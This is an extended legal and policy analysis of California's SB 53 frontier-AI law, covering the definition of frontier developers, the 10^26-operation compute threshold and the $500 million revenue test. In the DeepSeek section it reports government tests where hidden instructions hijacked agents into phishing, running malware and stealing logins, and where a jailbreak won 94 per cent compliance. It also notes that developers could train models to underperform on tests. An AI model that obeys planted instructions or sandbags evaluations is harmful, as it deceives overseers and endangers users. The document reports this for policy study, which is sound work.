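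The instructions for the act's annual review also favour the startup. They describe the definition's proper targets as developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier" of AI development, which suggests that some developers of frontier models are not at the frontier. The obvious example is a startup that adds a thin layer to someone else's model. The legislature also wrote in its findings that it did not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier.

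Counting only the compute a company itself used is awkward when related companies divide the work. Suppose a parent company has one subsidiary train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and pass the weights to a second subsidiary, which trains it with another 8 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model at 1.6 × 10^26 operations, yet neither subsidiary has used 10^26. The revenue test expressly adds affiliates together, but subdivision (h) does not mention them. A court could find that the parent used all the computing power through its subsidiaries, but it would be adding a step that the text does not spell out.

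The own-compute reading still seems the better one for an unrelated startup, because it gives the words "the person has used" their ordinary meaning. But no official guidance confirms it, and published opinions differ.

### What commentators have made of it

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, considers almost exactly this case, asking whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model must count the compute used to train the base model. He thinks the statute "seems to say yes". He bases this on the list of training stages in the compute definition, but does not discuss the condition in (h) about the person's own use, which is the startup's best defence.

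Curl is unhappy that, under the cumulative reading, Airbnb might technically qualify as a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Qwen for customer service. Airbnb makes heavy use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. To qualify, the compute used to train the Qwen model and fine-tune it would have to exceed 10^26 operations in total. Alibaba has not disclosed its training compute, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily check. Airbnb might also fall outside the definition for a reason Curl does not mention. A model rebuilt only to answer questions about bookings may no longer be "designed for generality of output", in which case it is not a foundation model.

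Curl also worries about excluding the original training run. Companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI, which build applications on AI models, could then fine-tune open-weight models and offer capabilities at or near the frontier with little oversight. He proposes counting all the compute behind a model but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. That would probably need new legislation. Curl says the Department of Technology can update the definition, but the act only lets it recommend changes.

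*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written late in the bill's passage, takes the opposite view. It argues that the definition covers only a person who has used 10^26 operations, "not someone else", and that companies fine-tuning another developer's model have no obligations. On this view, a bank or retailer with more than $500 million in revenue can stay out of the upper tier by licensing a base model and customising it. The post predicts that most large companies will do this, because building a frontier model is expensive and difficult, and that California will then try to regulate them as well.

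A reader commenting on the post quotes the counting rule in (i) and asks why a fine-tuner's total would not include the original training run. The objection is fair, and the post does not address it.

The post also quotes (h) with "foundation model" where the enacted text has "frontier model". If an earlier draft used "foundation model", that would explain why the final definition seems to impose the compute threshold twice. The earlier wording would also help the startup, because the only compute condition in that version of (h) concerned the person's own use.

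Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum both explain that later training adds to the compute total, but neither addresses cases where the developer changes partway through.

### A frontier model without a report

If only the startup's own compute counts, its model can be a frontier model for which nobody owes a transparency report. The startup owes none because it is not a frontier developer. The company that trained the original model is a frontier developer, but its duty arises when it deploys a model, and it has not deployed the startup's version. Any report it had to publish on the original would not describe the startup's changes. If the fine-tuning removed the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, that report would mislead readers about the version in use.

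The gap is wider when the original model is just under the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but on the own-compute reading neither company is a frontier developer. Nobody then has to report critical safety incidents involving the model, and the act's whistleblower chapter does not protect either company's staff.

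Before the act passed, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet asked for a statement that a frontier developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces their letter. *More on SB 53* makes the same request and points out that the original developer of an open-weight model may not know who modified it, or that anyone did. The act requires a transparency report for "a substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model but does not specify who must have modified it.

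The legislature did not add the sentence they wanted. The fear looks overdone for transparency reports, since the duty falls on a frontier developer that is itself deploying the new version. The duty to report incidents is less clear. A frontier developer must report those "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and it could be argued either way whether a copy fine-tuned by someone else is still one of "its" models. If the copy escaped control and killed someone because of a flaw already present in the original, it would be hard to argue that the incident did not pertain to the original.

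### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act also does not address who is responsible after someone modifies a general-purpose model, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), but the Commission answered the startup's question in guidelines it published in July 2025. A company that modifies another's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes compute as the indicative test for this. To meet this test, the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

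For the startup, a third of 2 × 10^26 is about 6.7 × 10^25, and it has used 5 × 10^24. It is nowhere near. The European rule is relative to the original model, while California's threshold is fixed, so the two can disagree in either direction:

| Original training | Added by another company | Frontier developer if all compute counts? | Frontier developer if only its own counts? | Provider under the EU's one-third test? |
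|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No (2.5%) |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No (22%) |
| 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes (40%) |
| 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes (60%) |
| 4 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No (30%) |

The guidelines also deal with the problem that Curl raises about Qwen. Freshfields explains that a modifier that does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it uses as its threshold a third of 10^25 operations for models in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10^23 for others. Oddly, the startup would become a provider only if it could not find out or estimate the original compute, because its 5 × 10^24 operations are far below a third of the true figure but above a third of 10^25. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these substitute figures as though they were the ordinary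 thresholds, which could lead many fine-tuners to think wrongly that the rules cover them.

A modifier that becomes a provider usually only has to document its own changes and the new training data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier takes on all the duties for that class, including notifying the Commission. The one-third test never applies to the original provider's own later training, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes as part of the same model's life cycle, regardless of how much compute it uses.

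The Commission's guidelines are not binding even in Europe, where only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Nothing in SB 53 would let a California court apply the guidelines' fraction. SB 1047's separate limit for fine-tuning would also have excluded this startup.

### Joint training, rented chips and commissioned models

Two companies might train a model together, each contributing 6 × 10^25 operations to a run of 1.2 × 10^26. If they set up a joint company to do it, that company has used the full amount and is the frontier developer. If they work under a contract instead, whether either is a frontier developer depends on what it means to "use" computing power. Each has paid for less than 10^26 operations, but if both directed the whole run, each could be said to have used all of it. This second reading seems closer to the act's purpose. SB 53 has no rule for consortia,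 whereas in the EU, Freshfields notes, the provider is typically the consortium's coordinator, or sometimes the consortium itself.

The definition depends on using computing power to train a model, not on owning the hardware. A startup that uses rented cloud capacity to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. The cloud company supplies the machines but doesn't choose the data, design the model or start the run, so it is hard to describe it as the trainer. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether customers intended to train a covered model, but SB 53 does not. A developer also doesn't "deploy" a model by placing its weights on a cloud company's machines for training, because the primary purpose is development.

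A company might also pay a specialist laboratory to train a model for it. EU law covers this case by defining "provider" to include a company that has a model developed and then markets it under its own name. California's definition has no equivalent phrase. The laboratory clearly "has trained" the model, but the customer may also have "initiated the training" by ordering it, and may have "used" the computing power it paid for. The parties may therefore want to settle the arrangement in the contract.

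### Universities

SB 53 has no exemption for universities, charities or non-commercial research. A private university that trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer. It would not be deploying the model if it shared the weights with another university so that researchers there could evaluate it. But sharing them so that chemists could use the model in their own work would be deployment, and the developer would have to publish a transparency report.

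For now, it is mostly hypothetical that a university would become a frontier developer. The committee describes academic institutions as lacking the computing power to do research at the scale of large developers. This is part of the case for CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the act proposes to create, within the University of California if possible. It is uncertain whether the act would cover the University of California itself, because a "frontier developer" must be a "person" and the chapter does not say whether that includes a public body.

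### Developers outside California

The act's definitions contain no territorial limit. A company can be a frontier developer without having its headquarters in California, doing business there, training its models there or offering them to Californians. "Deploy" means making a model available to "a third party", wherever that party is.

Lawyers have supplied their own limit on whom the act covers, based on where a model is available. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025), in *SB 53: California Sets Standards for AI Transparency*, describes the act as affecting developers that make a frontier model publicly available to Californians. A July 2026 Mondaq article about a similar Illinois law concludes that any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois is subject to that state's law "under its text", which in effect means every major frontier developer in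 the world.

For California, at least, that test is an inference, because public availability is not part of the act's definition. The inference makes sense for foreign companies, because California courts generally presume that state statutes do not govern conduct that happens entirely elsewhere, and the US Constitution limits how far one state can regulate business in another. Selling access to Californians clearly connects a developer in Paris to the state. But a company in San Francisco that trained a frontier model purely for its own use would be wrong to assume that keeping the model private exempts it. The act has rules about internal use because some models never reach the public.

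Open-weight models make a company's connection to California harder to judge. Suppose a company in China with no staff or property in the United States publishes a frontier model's weights online, and people in California download them. On Mondaq's account, the act applies because the model is accessible in the state. But the company could argue that it never aimed the model at California, and the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that it had jurisdiction over the company before trying to collect a penalty from abroad.

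The EU's AI Act addresses foreign developers more directly than SB 53 does. Its duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, including through a download or a cloud service. Most providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there before doing so. SB 53 does not require foreign developers to appoint a representative in California.

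## How well 10^26 operations marks the most capable models

SB 53 uses the number of operations needed to train a model as a proxy for risk because nobody can directly measure how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe. The threshold is useful only to the extent that models trained with more compute are more dangerous. By spring 2026, at least one model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations performed about as well as the best models of the previous summer. Forecasters also expected hundreds of models to pass the threshold by 2030.

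### The case for a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler (2024) link training compute to risk in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting its data shrink in a regular way as training compute grows. Models with smaller errors tend to do better on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue unintended aims. Each of these correlations is imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

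They still defend the compute threshold, mostly because the alternatives are harder to use at the start of training. A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will take. SB 53 relies on this estimate to cover a company from the first day of a run. A capability test needs a finished model, and a developer can choose favourable tests or train the model to underperform. Cutting compute without changing the training method, however, produces a worse model. A cloud company can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, assuming favourable rental prices, a cost that kept most start-ups and universities well below the threshold.

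President Biden's executive order set the threshold of 10^26 operations with future models in mind, whose abilities would be the hardest to predict. As of mid-2024, no developer had officially reported reaching it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have now probably passed it, and compute for the biggest models has been growing about fivefold a year. SB 53 therefore applies the order's threshold to current models.

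Training compute has correlated reasonably well with capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and the paper's estimates imply that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points if the training method stays the same. A single score hides differences between models, since some are better at coding and others at interpreting images, but the case for a compute threshold depends on the overall pattern.

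Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because in almost every case they knew of, later training added no more than about 14 per cent. Reinforcement learning has grown since then, so SB 53's broader count now looks like the better choice, even though it is messier.

### Better algorithms lower the compute a model needs

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of a threefold gain each year and gives an example in chips: a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Applied to California's threshold, the same rate gives:

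```
at the start       1.0 × 10^26
after one year     1.0 × 10^26 ÷ 3    ≈ 3.3 × 10^25
after two years    1.0 × 10^26 ÷ 3^2  ≈ 1.1 × 10^25
```

After two years, a developer could match the original model with about a ninth of the compute. If it had never trained anything larger, it would not be a frontier developer.

The threefold rate is very uncertain. To estimate it, Ho and Denain's team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, first worked out how much capability extra compute adds within a family of models trained in the same way. They had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. They then measured how much the best models had improved beyond what their extra compute would explain. This was about 0.3 points a year, equivalent to a sixfold fall in the compute needed for a given capability. The result depends heavily on the family used, with Llama 2 alone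 giving a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 alone a twentyfold one. The team distrusts the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it, and their full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold one.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, and still concludes that the threshold will need repeated updates. That rate may be too slow for language models. It resembles an older result for image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, fell 44-fold in seven years.

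| Estimate | Gain per year | Compute needed after two years to match a 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | About 1.7× | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 2.5 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^24 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, full range | 1× to 50× | 10^26 to 4 × 10^22 |

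All of these treat efficiency as a single rate that applies to everyone, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) think is a mistake. An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they removed individual improvements from small models and found that the ones they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They argue that most of the rest came from changes that help more at larger scales, above all the move from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to the transformers behind current chatbots. Their LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly poor level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

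If this finding is right, algorithmic progress has mainly helped developers that already had a lot of compute, and a small laboratory can't count on matching last year's best models with little compute. This gives some support to using a compute threshold in law, but I would not rely on it heavily, because the transformers tested had at most 29 million parameters and the larger gains are extrapolated.

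10^25 operations is also far more than these experiments used, so a developer with that much compute would probably get most of the benefit.

### Capable models below the threshold

A model trained with more compute can be less capable than another from the same company. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, 0.56 points below GPT-5, and the best models were gaining about that much in a year. Under SB 53, a developer could therefore owe a transparency report for an older, weaker model but not for its newest and best one.

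DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a clearer case, because the Chinese company published the figures needed to estimate its compute. According to its technical report, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), the model has 49 billion active parameters and trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

```
6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24
```

This estimate is less than a tenth of California's threshold of 10^26 operations. It leaves out later training and some of the computation used to relate distant parts of a long text, but including these would have to raise the total more than tenfold for the model to fall under the act.

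CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, then eight months old. DeepSeek reported that it matched models only two months old. CAISI's result is probably more reliable, because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public.

The eight-month gap still matters, especially in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of CAISI's tasks, against an estimated 32 per cent for V4 Pro. The two were much closer on science questions. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a similar lag, with open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. This is only indirect evidence about the threshold, because not all open-weight models are trained with little compute. But V4 Pro is an open-weight model, which anyone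 can download, and its training compute was far below 10^26 operations. A threshold that excludes such models may still identify most of the leading models at a given time, but models the law does not cover will soon reach the same capabilities.

### Computation at the time of use

A finished model also uses computation whenever it answers a question, a process called inference. Using more computation for inference can make a model more capable without changing its weights or adding to its training compute. The model can reason at greater length before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a programming problem one time in ten, and a program can check each attempt, then the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent.

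These extra attempts can use very little compute compared with training. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, recorded 190 million tokens of output when it ran V4 Pro through its main set of tests. At two operations per active parameter for each token, that comes to about 1.9 × 10^19 operations, or roughly one part in 500,000 of the compute for the model's original training run. Even a thousand times as many operations would be only about a fifth of 1 per cent of that training compute.

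*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference compute. It suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a system that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. This hundredfold reduction is plausible for problems with checkable answers, but less plausible when nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one, as with much laboratory advice.

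SB 53 therefore treats the same computation differently depending on its purpose. Attempts that a model generates for reinforcement learning probably count towards the total, but identical attempts that the finished model generates for a customer do not. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance, because developers can trade it against training. That would be hard to do in a definition that has to work from the first day of training, when the developer does not yet know how much computation customers will use. With an open-weight model, the developer may never find out.

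### What the DeepSeek tests found

Singer and Phillips-Robins use DeepSeek to argue that models below the threshold still carry some risk. They rely on federal tests in which CAISI compared three earlier DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results.

The testers hid malicious instructions in the work of agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, to see whether they would abandon the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests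 to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

The announcement of the results quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on American dominance in AI and the danger of relying on foreign models. This political message is a reason to want independent confirmation, but the gaps are too wide to be explained by presentation alone.

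The tests measured how well the models resisted misuse, which depends on how a developer trains a model to refuse and much less on how many operations it uses. The results therefore do not show that the compute threshold fails to mark the most capable models. The same evaluation found the DeepSeek models less capable, especially at software engineering and cyber tasks. A model that helps almost anyone who asks is most dangerous when it is also good at the task, and compute is evidence only of how good it is. Raising DeepSeek's compute above 10^26 operations would not have made its models refuse more, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for refusals.

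### How many models will cross the threshold

The opposite worry is that the law will cover too many models. In July 2026 Mondaq cited unnamed "analysts" who projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The figures match those in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published four months before Newsom signed SB 53.

Epoch first projected the size of the largest training run in each future year from spending on the computing cluster, performance per dollar, and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one roughly as they had been since 2010, with a few close to it and many far below. After adjusting for how many developers would stay near the frontier, it drew simulated models from this distribution and counted those above 10^26 operations. Its main scenario continued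 past trends, and two others allowed investment and the number of models to depart from them.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
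| Total above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Some of these inputs involved judgement. Epoch asked 13 of its staff for forecasts as a check, and cut the median spending figure from $300 billion because that figure implied too much demand for electricity.

So far the count appears to be below the median projection. Epoch identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26, and projected 10 by the start of 2026. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models over the threshold, and Mondaq still described the total as "only a handful" in July 2026. That is closer to the conservative scenario and, if accurate, means that reaching 30 by January 2027 would take a sharp increase in releases.

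Estimates of training compute may be inaccurate because developers have become more secretive about training. When Epoch AI compiled a list of models above 10^25 operations, it had to use test scores to find candidates, and the developers of several had disclosed too little for a direct estimate. Inferring compute from test scores becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. V4 Pro performs like GPT-5, so guessing its compute from its scores could easily give too high a figure. Such estimates also can't serve as independent evidence that compute predicts capability, because they are based on that assumption.

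The forecast also measures something different from the workload under SB 53. Epoch counted only notable models and treated all versions built on one original training run as a single model. California requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified version, so there could be more reports than models in the forecast. Epoch also did not forecast the number of developers, which could be much smaller than the number of models because one company can release many.

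Cheaper hardware makes it more likely that smaller companies will train models above 10^26 operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. At that rate, the training run that Heim and Koessler priced at $70 million in 2024 would cost about $15 million in 2030. The EU will have many models above its threshold sooner because that threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed it by the end of 2028.

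Whether 235 models would be too many depends on what the threshold is for. In Epoch's median scenario, 10^26 operations will be an average amount of compute for a notable model by 2030, but an average model then should be much better than a leading one from 2025. If algorithms keep adding 0.3 points a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 would be about 1.5 points ahead of one trained with the same compute in 2025, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A legislature worried about what the 2025 models could do would have good reason to keep all 235 covered, unless society had become better at coping with such models. A legislature that wanted to follow only the leading companies would have to raise the threshold. SB 53's findings support both aims, and the Department of Technology will have to deal with the conflict in its annual review.

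### Compute as a first filter

Critics have objected to compute thresholds from the start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which they want regulators to use only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Precautions should then depend on tests of the model itself. They compare this to how environmental regulators check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a full risk assessment.

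SB 53 follows this plan fairly closely, because crossing the threshold mainly triggers disclosure requirements. These are light enough to make a crude measure easier to defend.

The reply is strongest against the complaint that the threshold covers too many models. If a model turns out to be harmless, its developer has lost some time on paperwork, and not much in the lower tier. The EU lets a provider show that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. SB 53 has no such provision, so a large developer keeps its duties no matter how reassuring its test results are.

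Using the compute threshold as a first filter helps much less with models below it, because they never get a closer look. The EU has a partial remedy for this too, since the European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of users. No California official has that power. A company that trained only V4 Pro would have no obligations to the state under SB 53, even if its own engineers found that the model could help someone build a weapon.

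Heim and Koessler's answer on inference is reasonable but incomplete. They expected improvements made after pre-training to lift most models without much changing their order, partly because some techniques work better on larger models. If so, the models above 10^26 would remain the ones to examine first. But a catastrophe depends on what a model can do, whatever its rank, and smaller models improve too. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could allow for this with a roughly tenfold safety margin. That would lower California's threshold to 10^25, the same as the EU's, and V4 Pro's original training run would still fall just below it.

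## How the $500 million revenue test works

Once a company has trained a frontier model, its revenue determines whether it belongs in the act's upper tier. Section 22757.11(j) defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues" of more than $500 million "in the preceding calendar year".

A company's status as a frontier developer depends on what it has trained or started training to date, but the revenue test uses the previous calendar year. A retailer that had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and starts its first frontier training run in March 2027 is a large frontier developer from the first day of the run, even if it had no AI business in 2026.

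Revenue must exceed $500 million, so a company with exactly that much stays in the lower tier. The act doesn't adjust the figure for inflation. It has no rule for converting foreign currencies, which could matter to a developer in Europe or China with revenue near the threshold.

### Revenue from any product and any country

Subdivision (j) does not limit the revenue counted to sales of AI products or to customers in California. A developer with $30 million in revenue from AI and $600 million from selling lawnmowers in Germany is in the upper tier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), which compares SB 53 with New York's similar law, mistakenly calls the $500 million line a "cost threshold". What a company spends on a model does not affect its tier.

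*More on SB 53* objects to counting company-wide revenue. It cites about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and manufacturers, and argues that the test discourages them from building frontier models. That number makes the law look much broader than it is, because the law covers these companies only if they train a frontier model. Still, a bank that trained one would owe the full set of duties for its first model, while a startup with an identical model would not.

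### Run rate and calendar-year revenue

Young AI companies often describe their size by run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Suppose a startup's sales climb through 2026, reach $50 million in December and total $250 million for the year:

```
run rate in December 2026    12 × $50 million  = $600 million
revenue booked in 2026                           $250 million
```

The startup stays in the lower tier throughout 2027 because only the $250 million counts. If its sales stay at $50 million a month, it earns $600 million in 2027 and enters the upper tier on 1 January 2028. Until then, it could release several frontier models without publishing a framework. Likewise, a company whose revenue falls from $600 million in 2027 to $300 million in 2028 keeps the heavier duties until the end of 2028.

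A developer changes tier on 1 January, usually before its accountants have closed the previous year's books. A developer that finds out in February that its revenue last year was $505 million has already been in the upper tier for weeks, and the act gives it no extra time to write a framework. A company whose financial year ends in June has to calculate its calendar-year revenue separately.

The act doesn't specify when a sale counts as revenue. Suppose a customer pays $240 million on 1 December for a year of service, and the developer's other revenue for the year is $350 million. Ordinary accounting would recognise one month of the contract, or $20 million, by 31 December, for a total of $370 million. Counting cash when it arrives would give $590 million. The accounting approach seems the better reading, since companies normally use "revenues" in that sense, but a developer that relied on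 it would be taking a risk.

### Affiliates bring in the whole group

An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The revenue test therefore includes the revenue of parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies, however many holding companies stand between them.

A laboratory with a frontier model and revenue of $5 million is in the upper tier if a retailer with revenue of $40 billion wholly owns it, because the test counts affiliates' revenue. The laboratory is responsible for the framework and the risk summaries because it trained the model, and the retailer's revenue only determines the tier. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be a fifth of the laboratory's yearly revenue but negligible for the group. Goodwin's summary of the revenue test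 omits affiliates, so a reader at this laboratory could wrongly conclude that it belongs in the lower tier.

Companies can be affiliates without doing business with each other. If an investment firm owns most of an AI lab and most of a supermarket chain, the supermarkets' sales count towards the lab's total.

The word "collectively" means that developers must add the companies' revenues together, but the act doesn't address payments within a group. Suppose a parent company sells $400 million of goods to outsiders and pays its laboratory $150 million for research, and the laboratory has no other customers. The two companies' revenues add up to $550 million, but the group's consolidated accounts, which cancel internal payments, show $400 million. The consolidated figure is fairer because only $400 million came from outside the group, though the Attorney General could argue that "gross" revenues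 are revenues before any deductions.

### What counts as control

SB 53 defines "affiliate" but not "control". The California Department of Technology's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, repeats the definition of a large frontier developer without explaining control, affiliates or gross revenues. The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but the legislature removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

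A court would probably turn to other California statutes, which don't all define control in the same way. Section 160 of the Corporations Code generally defines it as the power to direct a corporation's management and policies. The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, defines it as holding more than half of the votes in any class of voting shares, controlling the election of most of the directors, or having the power to exercise a "controlling influence" over management.

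The choice matters most for minority investors and cloud partners. Suppose a cloud company with revenue of $100 billion owns 30 per cent of a startup with revenue of $300 million, supplies all its chips and sells access to its models. SB 53 doesn't count 30 per cent of the investor's revenue. It counts all of it or none:

```
cloud company does not control the startup    $300 million      lower tier
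cloud company controls the startup            $100.3 billion    upper tier
```

A cloud company's 30 per cent stake in a startup would not normally be control if other shareholders can outvote it. This is less certain if hundreds of small investors hold the rest, or if the cloud company can appoint most of the board. A right to veto a sale of the startup is different from a right to run it, but vetoes over the budget, senior staff and training plans might together amount to a controlling influence. If the startup cannot train without the chips supplied under its contract with the cloud company, it depends on that company, but a court would probably look for some right to decide what the startup does before finding control.

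Control doesn't require a financial stake. A charity that appoints a laboratory's board controls the laboratory even without owning shares, so the revenue of any other company the charity controls would also count toward the $500 million.

Outsiders often can't check any of this because investment agreements are usually private. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose their corporate identity and ownership each year. Illinois will require this from January 2027 and has adopted the same $500 million test, including affiliates, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

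### A laboratory bought in mid-year

An acquisition can immediately change a developer's tier, depending on the date used to determine its affiliates. For example, a company with 2026 revenue of $700 million might buy a laboratory with 2026 revenue of $80 million on 1 July 2027.

If the test uses the laboratory's current affiliates, the buyer's 2026 revenue counts as soon as the sale takes place on 1 July. The total is then $780 million, and the laboratory enters the upper tier that day. If the test uses the laboratory's affiliates in the year the revenue came in, the buyer's revenue doesn't count yet, because the buyer had no connection with the laboratory in 2026. The laboratory then stays in the lower tier at least until the end of 2027.

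The second reading creates another problem in 2028, when the test uses revenue from 2027, because the buyer was an affiliate for only half of that year. Suppose both companies earn the same as before, spread evenly over the year. Counting the buyer's revenue only from July gives $350 million, and the laboratory's $80 million brings the total to $430 million. The laboratory would stay out of the upper tier for another year, even though its owner's annual revenue is well above $500 million.

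Using today's affiliates is simpler and fits the act's purpose better, since a laboratory has its new owner's resources as soon as the sale closes. A difference from the privacy law offers some support for this reading. That law also tests gross revenues in the preceding calendar year, but it fixes the test "as of January 1". SB 53 omits those words, so a developer would find it harder to argue that its tier cannot change during the year. A cautious buyer would have a framework ready on the day of the purchase.

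This reading can also be the more lenient one. If a retailer sells its laboratory to independent investors in June, the retailer's revenue stops counting then, and a model the laboratory releases in July needs only the basic transparency report.

### What "gross" leaves open

"Gross" means before deductions, so a developer can't subtract its costs. A company that loses $3 billion a year on sales of $600 million is therefore in the upper tier. In most revenue-sharing deals, the developer can't subtract its partner's share either. If a laboratory takes $520 million from its own customers and owes a fifth of it to an investor, it keeps $416 million, but its gross revenue is still $520 million.

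Resale is harder. Suppose a laboratory earns $180 million directly, and customers of a cloud platform pay another $400 million to use its models. The platform keeps $100 million of this and passes on $300 million. The laboratory's revenue could be either of two figures:

```
laboratory is the seller, platform is its agent    $180m + $400m = $580 million
platform buys access and resells it                $180m + $300m = $480 million
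```

Under US accounting rules, the company that controls a service before it reaches the customer records the full price as revenue, while an agent records only its fee. SB 53 doesn't adopt this rule or any other, but it is the obvious starting point. If it applies, the terms of a sales contract could determine whether a developer exceeds the $500 million threshold.

Money from investors is not revenue in any ordinary sense, and section 25120 of California's Revenue and Taxation Code expressly excludes the proceeds of issuing shares from its definition of "gross receipts". That definition generally includes interest, but not what a company earns by investing the cash it keeps to run its business. Even if a court used that definition for SB 53, interest alone would probably not put a laboratory with $12 billion in the bank into the upper tier.

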